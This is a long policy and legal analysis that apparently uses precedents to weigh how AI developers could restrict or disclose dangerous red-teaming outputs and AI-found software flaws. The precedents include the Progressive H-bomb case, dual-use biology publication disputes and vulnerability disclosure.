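Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate whose own article officials had cut in 1950, took the other side. He believed that getting from the public sources to Morland's text would take "extensive analysis and creativity". Kosta Tsipis, a physicist who gave a statement as a friend of the court, thought the article contained nowhere near enough information to build a weapon but could shorten the time another nation needed to build one.

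Bethe and Kidder worked out in private letters why they disagreed. Kidder thought a foreign team would certainly find the published articles and deduce the secret by reading them side by side. Bethe replied that the real difference was whether one considered the articles "independently, or collected together". Goodale thought the government's argument about collection would apply to every invention, because every invention combines facts in the public domain.

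The magazine also objected to Warren's remark that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy. Its lawyers said that a judge should not decide what the press needs to print. Morland held that the article's value depended on its accuracy.

The procedure favored the government. Warren decided on written statements, without cross-examination, and rejected a proposal by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for an independent panel of experts because he expected it would only add more opinions. Two government experts alleged in a sealed statement that Morland must have had help from someone with access to secret designs, and the defense could not answer this openly. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to justify the charge. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

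Then Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a government report on weapons tests of June 1956 on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government conceded that a second report, also publicly available there, revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret. Gerald Marsh, another of the four physicists, swore that the first report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and much more, though the government disputed this.

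The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused on June 15, giving his reasons in a sealed appendix. He held that an accidental declassification did not legally put the reports in the "public domain". He acknowledged that two of the three concepts might already have been public in March, but thought only Morland had described all three fully and correctly. The ruling on declassification may be legally sound, since otherwise one clerk's error could release anything. But it has little bearing on uplift, because a foreign scientist who copied the report at Los Alamos had learned its contents whatever their legal status.

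### How the case ended and what it settled

Both the appeals court and the Supreme Court declined to speed up the case. In its appeal brief, the government argued for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical data because they are not an essential part of expressing ideas. A three-judge panel in Chicago heard the appeal in mid-September.

By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had made the argument almost irrelevant. As a hobby, he had run a contest for hydrogen bomb designs drawn from public information, which the first design classified by the Department of Energy would win. He put what he had learned into a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The Department classified the letter and obtained an order against a student newspaper at Berkeley, but the Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case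 against *The Progressive* the next day, and the *Chicago Tribune* published the letter later that week. Morland's article appeared in November.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the appeals court vacated the injunction. The U.S. Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit's published entry for October 1, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), lists the outcome only as "DISMISSED", with no opinion.

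The case produced one trial judge's preliminary injunction, and no higher court approved or rejected his reasoning. It shows that a judge can be persuaded to restrain a private author under the Atomic Energy Act, but it binds no other court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call it the only case in which a court squarely addressed information that is secret from birth. That slightly overstates what the court did. Warren applied the Act to a private author's work, but his March opinion does not examine whether Congress meant the Act to cover private ideas, the question that had troubled government lawyers in the 1960s. He also said he would have granted the injunction without any statute. The case therefore left the "born classified" reading in place without testing it. DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that the government was relieved to withdraw with that reading still untested.

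### When a model does the compiling

In Warren's version of the compilation argument, Morland's article was worth restraining because few people would have had the patience and judgment to assemble it. A language model supplies plenty of patience and a growing amount of judgment, which can either strengthen or weaken the argument.

Suppose a laboratory's unreleased model combines scattered public facts into a workable plan that nobody has written down before. Bethe's point about articles "collected together" applies fully, even if each fact is in a library. An automated run might also produce hundreds of such plans, which would make the argument stronger than it was in 1979.

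If anyone with a free downloadable model can get the same plan by asking for it, Kidder is right. A hostile reader is very unlikely to miss the connection, and an order against one copy achieves almost nothing because the next person can generate another. The argument therefore fails, even though the output is the same.

Whether the ability to combine the facts is public therefore matters more than whether the facts themselves are public. This depends on what other people's models can do at the time. Restricting an output could be justified in January and pointless by autumn, so any restriction based on compilation should have a review date. A judge would also need evidence about rival models, which developers may be unwilling to provide.

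A lawsuit to stop publication can also confirm that the material is accurate. DeVolpi and colleagues thought Morland's ideas were of almost no use to another country without official confirmation. The government admitted in a sealed filing that its lawsuit had confirmed that the article was essentially correct. A lawsuit over one of a model's many compilations would likewise reveal that this one is probably right.

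Volume is a more practical obstacle. The government's case against one magazine article took 18 days to reach an injunction, and the government said four cabinet-level secretaries had personally considered the matter. Courts could not repeat that process for every scenario logged in a single night of testing.

### Whose speech is it?

The First Amendment limits government control of AI-generated text only if that text counts as speech. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether it does. They expect courts to treat a model as a tool and to protect text that a person uses it to produce, but they think courts are unlikely to give the model rights of its own. Their closest comparison is *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that protected corporate spending on political speech. They argue that a language model, like money, can amplify a speaker's views.

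They want dangerous AI restricted, so they are conceding a point that makes their own policies harder to defend. But they also advise lawmakers to assume strong protection to avoid losing in court, so their view is partly a cautious planning assumption.

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a law review article by P. N. Salib, takes the opposing position. One argument for this position is that, under the reasoning of *Citizens United*, corporations are protected because they are associations of citizens, and a language model contains no citizens.

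A better argument is that speech normally has somebody who means to convey it. Burning a flag in protest, for example, is protected expression, but accidentally dropping one into a fire is not. A person who types a request to an AI often doesn't know what the answer will contain.

Mark and Scher reply that a user's speech is still speech when the tool is unpredictable. This is convincing when somebody asks a model for an essay, reads it and posts it, but much less so for automated red-teaming, where one model writes the request, another answers it and perhaps nobody reads either. The testers want to measure the target model, not to convey the attack plan it writes.

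Listeners also have rights, and the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans may want to read it. But Mark and Scher do not think an audience is enough to make a sound speech, just as a falling tree does not become a speaker because a passer-by hears it. A log that no one has read also lacks an audience.

The position changes when a researcher picks a passage from the log and puts it in a paper, because choosing what to print, as Morland's editors did, is plainly human expression. If this is right, an output's claim to protection is weakest when a machine creates it and strongest when a person wants to publish it. That would help a government defend rules on how laboratories store unread outputs, unless those rules also stopped researchers from describing what they had found.

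Mark and Scher apply the 1979 precedent to proposals for classifying AI research. They argue that a secrecy label restrains nobody until the government enforces it, and note that newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers despite such labels. Enforcement against publication would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet Stewart's test. They doubt that speculative risks would meet it. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but the government would have no comparable AI disaster to point to.

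A single output may be easier to restrain than a field of research, because a plan to spread a known pathogen concerns an established danger. Immediacy is harder to show, since the reader would still need materials, skill and time. A working attack on a computer system meets the immediacy requirement better than Morland's article did, because somebody could use it the same day, but the damage may not be irreparable if the system's owner can fix the flaw.

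The government might have an easier time defending a licensing system for releasing models. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But that ban concerned help for particular groups, and a published output is available to everyone, so the case gives less support for restraining individual texts.

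### What an injunction leaves alone

Warren barred the defendants from publishing, communicating or disclosing the Restricted Data in the article. He did not bar Morland from thinking about hydrogen bombs or order the magazine to destroy its manuscript. A similar order against an AI developer would stop it from releasing an output and probably from sending it to an outside contractor. Like the Act, the order would not stop the developer from creating or keeping the output. Nor would it stop the developer from training a model on the output, unless the judge treated training as disclosure.

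The order also bound only the defendants and people acting with them. Hansen had never seen Morland's article and was free to work out his own version. In 1979, a determined hobbyist could rediscover the design independently with the help of a contest, and doing so would be easier now.

A government that cannot obtain an injunction may still prosecute after publication. Justice White made this point in the U.S. Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers decision and added that he could uphold convictions on facts that would not justify a prior restraint. The magazine's lawyers did not contest this power. The threat of prosecution may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a conviction does not retrieve information that has already been published.

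Officials can ask for an injunction only if they know there is something to stop. In 1979 they knew because Rathjens and then the editors sent them the article. They would not normally know about a scenario in a developer's unpublished logs.

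## Publication disputes over dangerous research and modelled attacks

Outside the nuclear field, US policy has the opposite default and lets scientists publish their findings unless someone stops them. Usually nobody tries until there is a manuscript. Most disputes have been in biology, which produces a lot of dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause serious harm.

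### The presumption of openness

In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Fundamental research here means basic or applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike the results of proprietary research or industrial development. In a statement six days later, the White House (1985) said that the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, officials were to rely mainly on classification, according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

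Officials therefore had only two choices, open publication or classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, an article on dual-use biology. Classification is also impractical once scientists have done the work in an ordinary university laboratory, where nobody needed a clearance to see it.

Export controls can restrict unclassified technical information, so they look like a possible middle way. But Knezo (2003), in *“Sensitive But Unclassified” and Other Federal Security Controls*, notes that the two main sets of US export rules exclude fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental partly because its authors share it, so authors who hold back part of a paper for safety may lose the exemption for that part, which gives them an incentive to publish everything.

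NSDD-189 fits AI red-teaming poorly. Developers pay for most of their own testing and treat the logs as proprietary, so its presumption of openness was not written for them. But the directive also doesn't require anyone to restrict such material. A developer can keep its red-team outputs private or post them online, and in most fields no official has to approve either choice.

### A modelled attack on the milk supply

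The closest precedent for an AI-generated threat scenario is a modelling paper that involved no laboratory work. Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his graduate student Yifan Liu estimated how many casualties would result if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the US milk supply. They also proposed defenses, such as locking milk tanks and trucks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May 2005.

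Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), asked the journal to withhold a paper on poisoned milk, calling it a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The decision belonged to the journal's publisher, the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution. Its officials delayed the paper, met with the government, and concluded that an attacker would learn nothing important that was not already on the web. HHS still disagreed, but the Academy published the paper at the end of June without substantive changes, as Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online*.

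The objection came late. Wein said he had discussed the work with HHS, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry the previous autumn. He then sent the paper to an HHS official who had asked to see it, and when he heard nothing back, he assumed there was no problem. He also described the scenario in a *New York Times* essay that May, so withholding the paper would have concealed the calculations but not the idea.

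Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association criticized the Academy's "nothing new" defense in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. He thought it addressed only the risk from organized terrorists, when a disturbed person might copy an idea from the news. His point is fair and resembles Bostrom's attention hazard, but it applies to the dispute as much as to the paper. By Detlefsen's count, more than 500 newspapers carried the story. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had raised the same scenario privately with the industry in 2002, and government scientists had studied a version of it in the 1950s.

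The model also had errors, partly because some of the evidence on whether such an attack would work was in files that neither Wein nor an ordinary peer reviewer could see. Detlefsen said that two studies of how well normal processing protects milk contradicted one of Wein's main assumptions, but he conceded that neither was public. During the delay, officials told the Academy that dairies had improved their processing since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper suggested. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, doubted that terrorists could obtain the toxin as easily as the model assumed.

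There is little evidence that publishing the paper made milk safer or that it helped anyone plan an attack. Wein hoped publication would put pressure on a slow government and industry. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, noted that many food protection guidelines were voluntary and that public attention could help officials get companies to follow them. But Detlefsen credited the new safeguards, such as seals on milk tankers, to private cooperation with the government.

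The journal had followed the best procedure available, a pledge it made in 2003 with more than 20 others to review sensitive papers for security risks. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the dispute showed the pledge was not enough without real guidelines. Detlefsen favored Brian Gorman's proposal for a vetting system in which a flagged paper would be temporarily off limits while scientists and officials discussed it, with a hearing if they could not agree. Gorman's system resembles a provisional hold on AI outputs, but it would begin only when a paper was in line for publication.

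### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had reached a similar result using a different method. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but they had caught it from birds, not from each other. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

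The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The advice was not binding. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, accepted it, and both journals waited, as reported in CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

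Public health scientists might need the redacted details, but no system existed for giving the details only to them. According to Scientific American, many people also argued that the export rules allowed the authors to publish everything or nothing, but not a redacted version.

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

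NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons of both the majority and the minority, who disagreed about what Fouchier's paper contained. The majority thought it did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought it did, and that someone could misuse the information in the near term. The 18 specialists had two days, a classified briefing and the authors in the room. A reviewer sorting thousands of AI outputs has much less to go on, so if a scheme depends on reviewers' judgments, we should expect serious disagreement about the outputs that matter most.

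The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine strains, though they said this needed more research to confirm. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently, that too much attention to the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Both sides were making forecasts, and the board's reversal does not prove that the expected benefits arrived, though it is often treated as a victory for openness.

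NIH accepted the new advice on April 20. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Fouchier still could not submit his revised paper because the Dutch government was using export law to stop him. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block publication outright, but no law allowed it. European export rules let them demand a license for applied research but not for fundamental research. Fouchier said his work was fundamental, but on other occasions he described its purpose as preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) gives the possible penalty for publishing without a license as six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest, received the license in April, and published in *Science* in June.

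Erasmus then went to court to overturn the requirement. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar studies would also need permits, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus already had its license and so had no case. In the presentation *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015), a Dutch political scientist who followed the dispute closely, described the legal basis for requiring such licenses as still unclear. As in the *Progressive* case, the dispute ended before a higher court had decided whether the government had the power it claimed, though the threat had already led Fouchier to apply for a license.

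### The missing botulinum sequence

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found it in a sample from a sick baby and believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. The team left the toxin's genetic sequence out of the papers because they feared it could help someone make a weapon.

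The department originally told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) found that the idea was Arnon's and that the editors had agreed to it. Federal officials who met him in May 2012 had not recommended it. They wanted a sample of the microbe to test the nation's stockpiled treatments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the sample in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

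Arnon also refused to give the sequence to other botulinum researchers. One of them, Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School, said that without it, laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. Worried about hackers, Arnon's team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives, but he warned the journal's editors that anyone could request it under California's public records act.

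Other scientists later tested the toxin and found it less dangerous than Arnon had thought. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported in June 2015 that an existing antitoxin neutralized it, according to CIDRAP. FDA scientists, who knew of the early results, had published the sequence in December 2014. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the California team had tested an older, weaker antitoxin.

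*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the secrecy limited how many groups could work on a treatment, although the lack of a treatment was the reason for the secrecy. The secrecy also made Arnon's claim harder to check. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, approved of keeping the sequence from the public but thought qualified laboratories should have received it in confidence. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release. David Relman, who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, told *Scientific American* that the California group had done the right thing.

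Withholding the sequence from the public was reasonable given what Arnon believed in 2013. Making the CDC wait more than two years for the microbe is much harder to justify. A developer that keeps an alarming biological design entirely to itself risks the same mistake, since the people best able to recognize that the design is harmless may work elsewhere.

### The drug-discovery model

The first well-known AI case came in 2022. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses machine learning to look for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked the company to give a talk on how such software could be misused. The company's researchers later wrote that they had never thought about misuse before.

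The researchers changed their software, which normally avoided toxic molecules, to seek them out instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. The results were only predictions, but the researchers produced them on an in-house server with a tool they already owned.

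Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They published the number of candidates, charts of predicted toxicity and a warning to their field. They did not print the new molecules, and they shared some details of the method only with the journal's reviewers. In a later presentation, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins said that Spiez had approved the article before submission, and that the editor and reviewers made further cuts after the authors had censored it themselves. Publication took five months, and the article then came out by accident before anyone had told the authors.

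The review was careful, and everyone involved took part voluntarily. Its practical value is less certain, because the authors acknowledged that their software resembled publicly available open-source tools. Withholding the method would slow down only people who could not adapt those tools themselves.

The article got attention. Ekins spoke with White House officials the same month, gave talks to arms control bodies and received a call from the FBI. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the authors proposed making users prove their credentials before they could obtain models or data that are easy to misuse. Ekins credited the article with getting more people to engage with the problem, but he also asked whether it should have been published at all, and advised researchers to ask before starting whether such work should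 be done.

The careful review covered only the article, although the list was more hazardous. For months, no formal system controlled the list, and the journal learned of it only because the authors chose to write about it.

### Writers paid to imagine attacks

France's defense ministry set up Red Team Défense, in which science-fiction writers and illustrators work with scientists and military experts to imagine threats the country could face between 2030 and 2060. The ministry publishes some of the scenarios and keeps others confidential to avoid giving adversaries ideas.

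Wein and Liu wrote a paper for publication, and officials then objected to it. The French writers know from the start that the ministry may keep their work confidential, so withholding a scenario breaks no promise to them. The ministry can also publish an entertaining story about a future war without the analysis behind it. AI developers could similarly publish the general type of threat and the model's failure rate while withholding the detailed plan.

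The comparison is limited because a few writers produce a small number of scenarios that officials can discuss one by one, while a red-teaming run produces thousands of outputs. A writer's premise for 2050 also rarely contains instructions that anyone could use today.

### Why the objections came too late

By the time a manuscript exists, too many people usually know its contents to keep them secret. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference before the NSABB saw the paper. Wein had briefed several agencies and industry representatives. Reviewers, editors and collaborators also have copies. The authors' careers also depend on publishing.

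Lewis and colleagues argue that trying to impose secrecy at this stage can make things worse. A public fight draws attention to the information, shows hostile readers which methods experts fear most, and rewards scientists who want notoriety. Few people, for example, would have read the milk paper, a mathematical model of the dairy industry, if officials had not called it a road map for terrorists.

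The NSABB concluded in 2012 that institutions should identify dual-use problems early in the research rather than when a paper is ready. But early review is limited because scientists often do not know what they will find. Fouchier's project had passed through the funding process and met extra laboratory safety requirements, and he had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule before he tried to publish. Van der Bruggen thought reviewers should consider misuse when a project is funded and keep checking afterwards, because results and political circumstances change.

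Automated red-teaming makes early review easier in one respect. Fouchier's team was surprised by how well its experiment worked, but a developer that tests a model for biological weapons knowledge is looking for dangerous answers, so it can decide before the run where the outputs will go, who will read them and whom to call if one looks real. Some results will still be unexpected, but the developer no longer has the main excuse for waiting until a paper is written to start the discussion.

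Early restriction can still withhold information from defenders, who sometimes benefit from openness. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2001 case in which Australian scientists, while looking for a way to control mice, made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone would try the same with smallpox. But some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the flu papers offer, although another Australian group thought the result was predictable and the experiment should not have been done.

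### US policy since 2012

The US government announced its first policy on dual-use life sciences research in March 2012, just before the NSABB's second vote on the flu papers. The policy shifted attention from the manuscript to how research is funded and conducted. Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017, and in 2024 the government combined them into a single policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

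The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The government released the replacement on July 28, 2026, as announced in NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society, including an information hazard. A proposal that might lead to such research must go to an independent review body before an agency can fund it. Scientists must also keep checking their work. If they find that a project may fall under the ban, they must stop immediately and notify the funding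 agency within 24 hours. This comes closer to control at the moment of creation than anything in the earlier disputes, although it depends on scientists recognizing what they have made.

The policy is much weaker on publication. It only suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures and that editors consider giving risky papers extra scrutiny. An editor who received something like Fouchier's paper today would have little more official guidance than *Science* had in 2011.

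The policy does not cover most AI outputs. It allows purely computational research, even if the research designs new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The rules begin to apply when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. They bind researchers and institutions that receive or apply for federal life sciences money, and the government only encourages others to follow them. It acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. It has also asked the science office to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, a step that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasized.

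There is a good argument for waiting until somebody plans to make the agent, because a design on a server cannot infect anyone and making the agent takes skill and equipment. But the argument weakens as AI systems provide more of the skill, and waiting does not protect against theft of the design by someone who already has a laboratory. The policy also does not cover a list of toxic chemicals like Urbina's or a written plan like Wein and Liu's, unless the work behind it is federally funded and involves a biological agent or toxin.

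Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The executive order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until the agencies issue their own guidance and the new review system is in place. Neither measure gives officials a general power to stop a private AI developer from publishing a threat scenario. Unless another law applies, such as export controls or the Atomic Energy Act, they can only ask the developer not to publish, as Simonson asked the Academy in 2005.

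## Cryptographic and software weaknesses, including those AI found in 2026

Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually keep it secret at first, although no general law requires this. They report it privately to whoever can fix it, allow some time, and then publish. This works because the product's maker can fix the flaw, which loses most of its value to attackers once users install the update. After that, there is little reason to keep it secret. No update can make a nerve agent harmless, so there is no obvious time to stop withholding the recipe.

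A software flaw can remain dangerous after a fix is released. Attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, so people who are slow to update are in more danger than before.

In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and helps protect systems for the US government, warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). A better algorithm protects future messages but not the copies somebody has already taken. If those copies contain medical records or the names of informants, the harm could last for decades. Cryptographic weaknesses therefore fall somewhere between ordinary bugs and weapon designs, because people can replace the broken algorithm but can't undo all of the damage.

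### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The finder first confirms that the flaw is real, then privately sends the maker a report detailed enough to reproduce it. If the maker has no private channel for reports, or if the flaw affects dozens of products, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help. The maker checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is and writes a fix, while the two sides agree on a date for disclosing the flaw. On that date the maker releases the fix with a short notice. Many finders withhold the technical details for a few more weeks while users update.

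The process depends on its deadline, because without one a company could leave a flaw unrepaired for years while its customers knew nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, made 90 days the usual limit, and the CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45. When the time runs out, they can publish even if no repair exists. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero shortens its limit to seven days, since secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

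Coordinated disclosure restricts a finding from the moment of discovery, as a provisional hold would, but those who can fix the flaw learn of it immediately, and the restriction has a set end date. The US government promotes the practice. In July 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others released guidance on setting up a disclosure program.

### When the government finds the flaw

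Government agencies also look for flaws, and they have a reason not to report them, since an unrepaired flaw can let them spy. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh reporting a flaw against keeping it secret for spying. The White House published the current charter for this process in November 2017.

An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies, which have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, an interagency board decides, by vote if necessary. It considers how many people rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful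 the flaw is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the product's maker should normally be told within seven business days. The board must reconsider each year any flaw it decides to keep secret.

The charter allows agreements with foreign governments and private companies to limit what an agency may disclose. It governs only what the government does with a flaw. A developer that reports a flaw to the NSA gives the agency the option of using it, but the charter does not stop the developer from also telling the product's maker.

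Keeping a software flaw secret makes sense only if others are unlikely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart's 2017 RAND study of more than 200 secret flaws, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6 percent of such a collection in a year. At that rate, the risk of rediscovery is fairly small, but a secret flaw can also be stolen. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through hospitals and businesses worldwide using a Windows flaw that, according to Microsoft, was stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier, but many of the victims hadn't installed it. AI may also have raised the rate of rediscovery well above RAND's estimate, since several developers now use similar models to search the same software for flaws.

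### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have adapted coordinated disclosure to the flaws their models find. In its June 2025 policy, OpenAI promised to report flaws in other people's software privately, but deliberately left the timing open because it expected its models to find more complicated flaws that would take longer to repair. Google applies its 90-day disclosure deadline to flaws found by its AI system Big Sleep. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is. Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws that Claude discovers also sets a 90-day default, and Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a repair before publishing the details.

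Anthropic also has people check serious findings before it reports them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can produce reports far faster than they can read them. If most of those reports are false, the volunteers may miss the true ones and leave real flaws unfixed.

Of the three policies, OpenAI's open-ended timing is the most flexible and gives the public the least protection when a maker is slow to fix a flaw. All three assume that someone owns the flawed product and can fix it, but no single owner can fix a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm. Such a weakness affects every product that uses the algorithm, and the only full fix may be to replace the algorithm everywhere.

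### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA first tried to restrict private cryptographic research when universities and businesses took up the subject in the 1970s. Until then, most demand for secure communication had come from soldiers and diplomats, but electronic banking and mail created civilian demand. The agency feared that academics might publish methods resembling the government's own, which could help foreign powers break US codes.

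In 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funded much of this research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten, a program director, replied that the foundation's lawyers had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none. The visitors said they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten refused to accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why," but agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals.

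The following April, the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act, which is still in force, to stop George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from disclosing a cipher device for protecting computers. Davida had applied for a patent, which is how such inventions come to the government's attention. A second order that year covered a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. Both cases attracted wide publicity, and the NSA withdrew the orders within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, told Congress that the law was sound but that officials had not paid enough attention to how they applied it. He said a board of the agency's most senior experts would have to approve any future order.

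The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography are born classified, but it warned that they might acquire that status by regulation or agreement if Congress did nothing. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, but six of them covered inventions from the 1930s. Secrecy about how to make codes can evidently last as long as a government still uses similar methods.

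The committee also described a rule that resembles a provisional hold. Under President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order on classification, if an employee or contractor at an agency without the power to classify produced information that seemed to need classifying, they had to protect it and send it to an agency with that power, which had 30 days to decide. The official who oversaw the system reported in September 1980 that nobody had yet used the rule, so it provides a model for a hold with a deadline but no evidence of how one works in practice.

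After the 1978 orders, Inman wanted researchers to show the NSA their papers before publication. The American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and officials to discuss this. The committee was uneasy that the group's public members had "accepted on faith" that open research created threats nobody could describe to them. Those members had also not received a 1978 Justice Department opinion that found serious First Amendment problems with the arms export rules' restrictions on private cryptographic research, though the NSA's lawyers disagreed with it.

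In 1981 the study group recommended voluntary review, with Davida dissenting. Authors could send papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. The agency requested few, and academic cryptography flourished. The arrangement took little effort and was fairly harmless, but it could keep a paper unpublished only if everyone with a copy agreed to withhold it. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, and John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it online.

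### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had more power over exports. US rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies generally had to sell weakened versions abroad. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and people abroad scanned it back into computers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing.

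The government also tried to shape the encryption people used at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys to unlock them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned it (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*).

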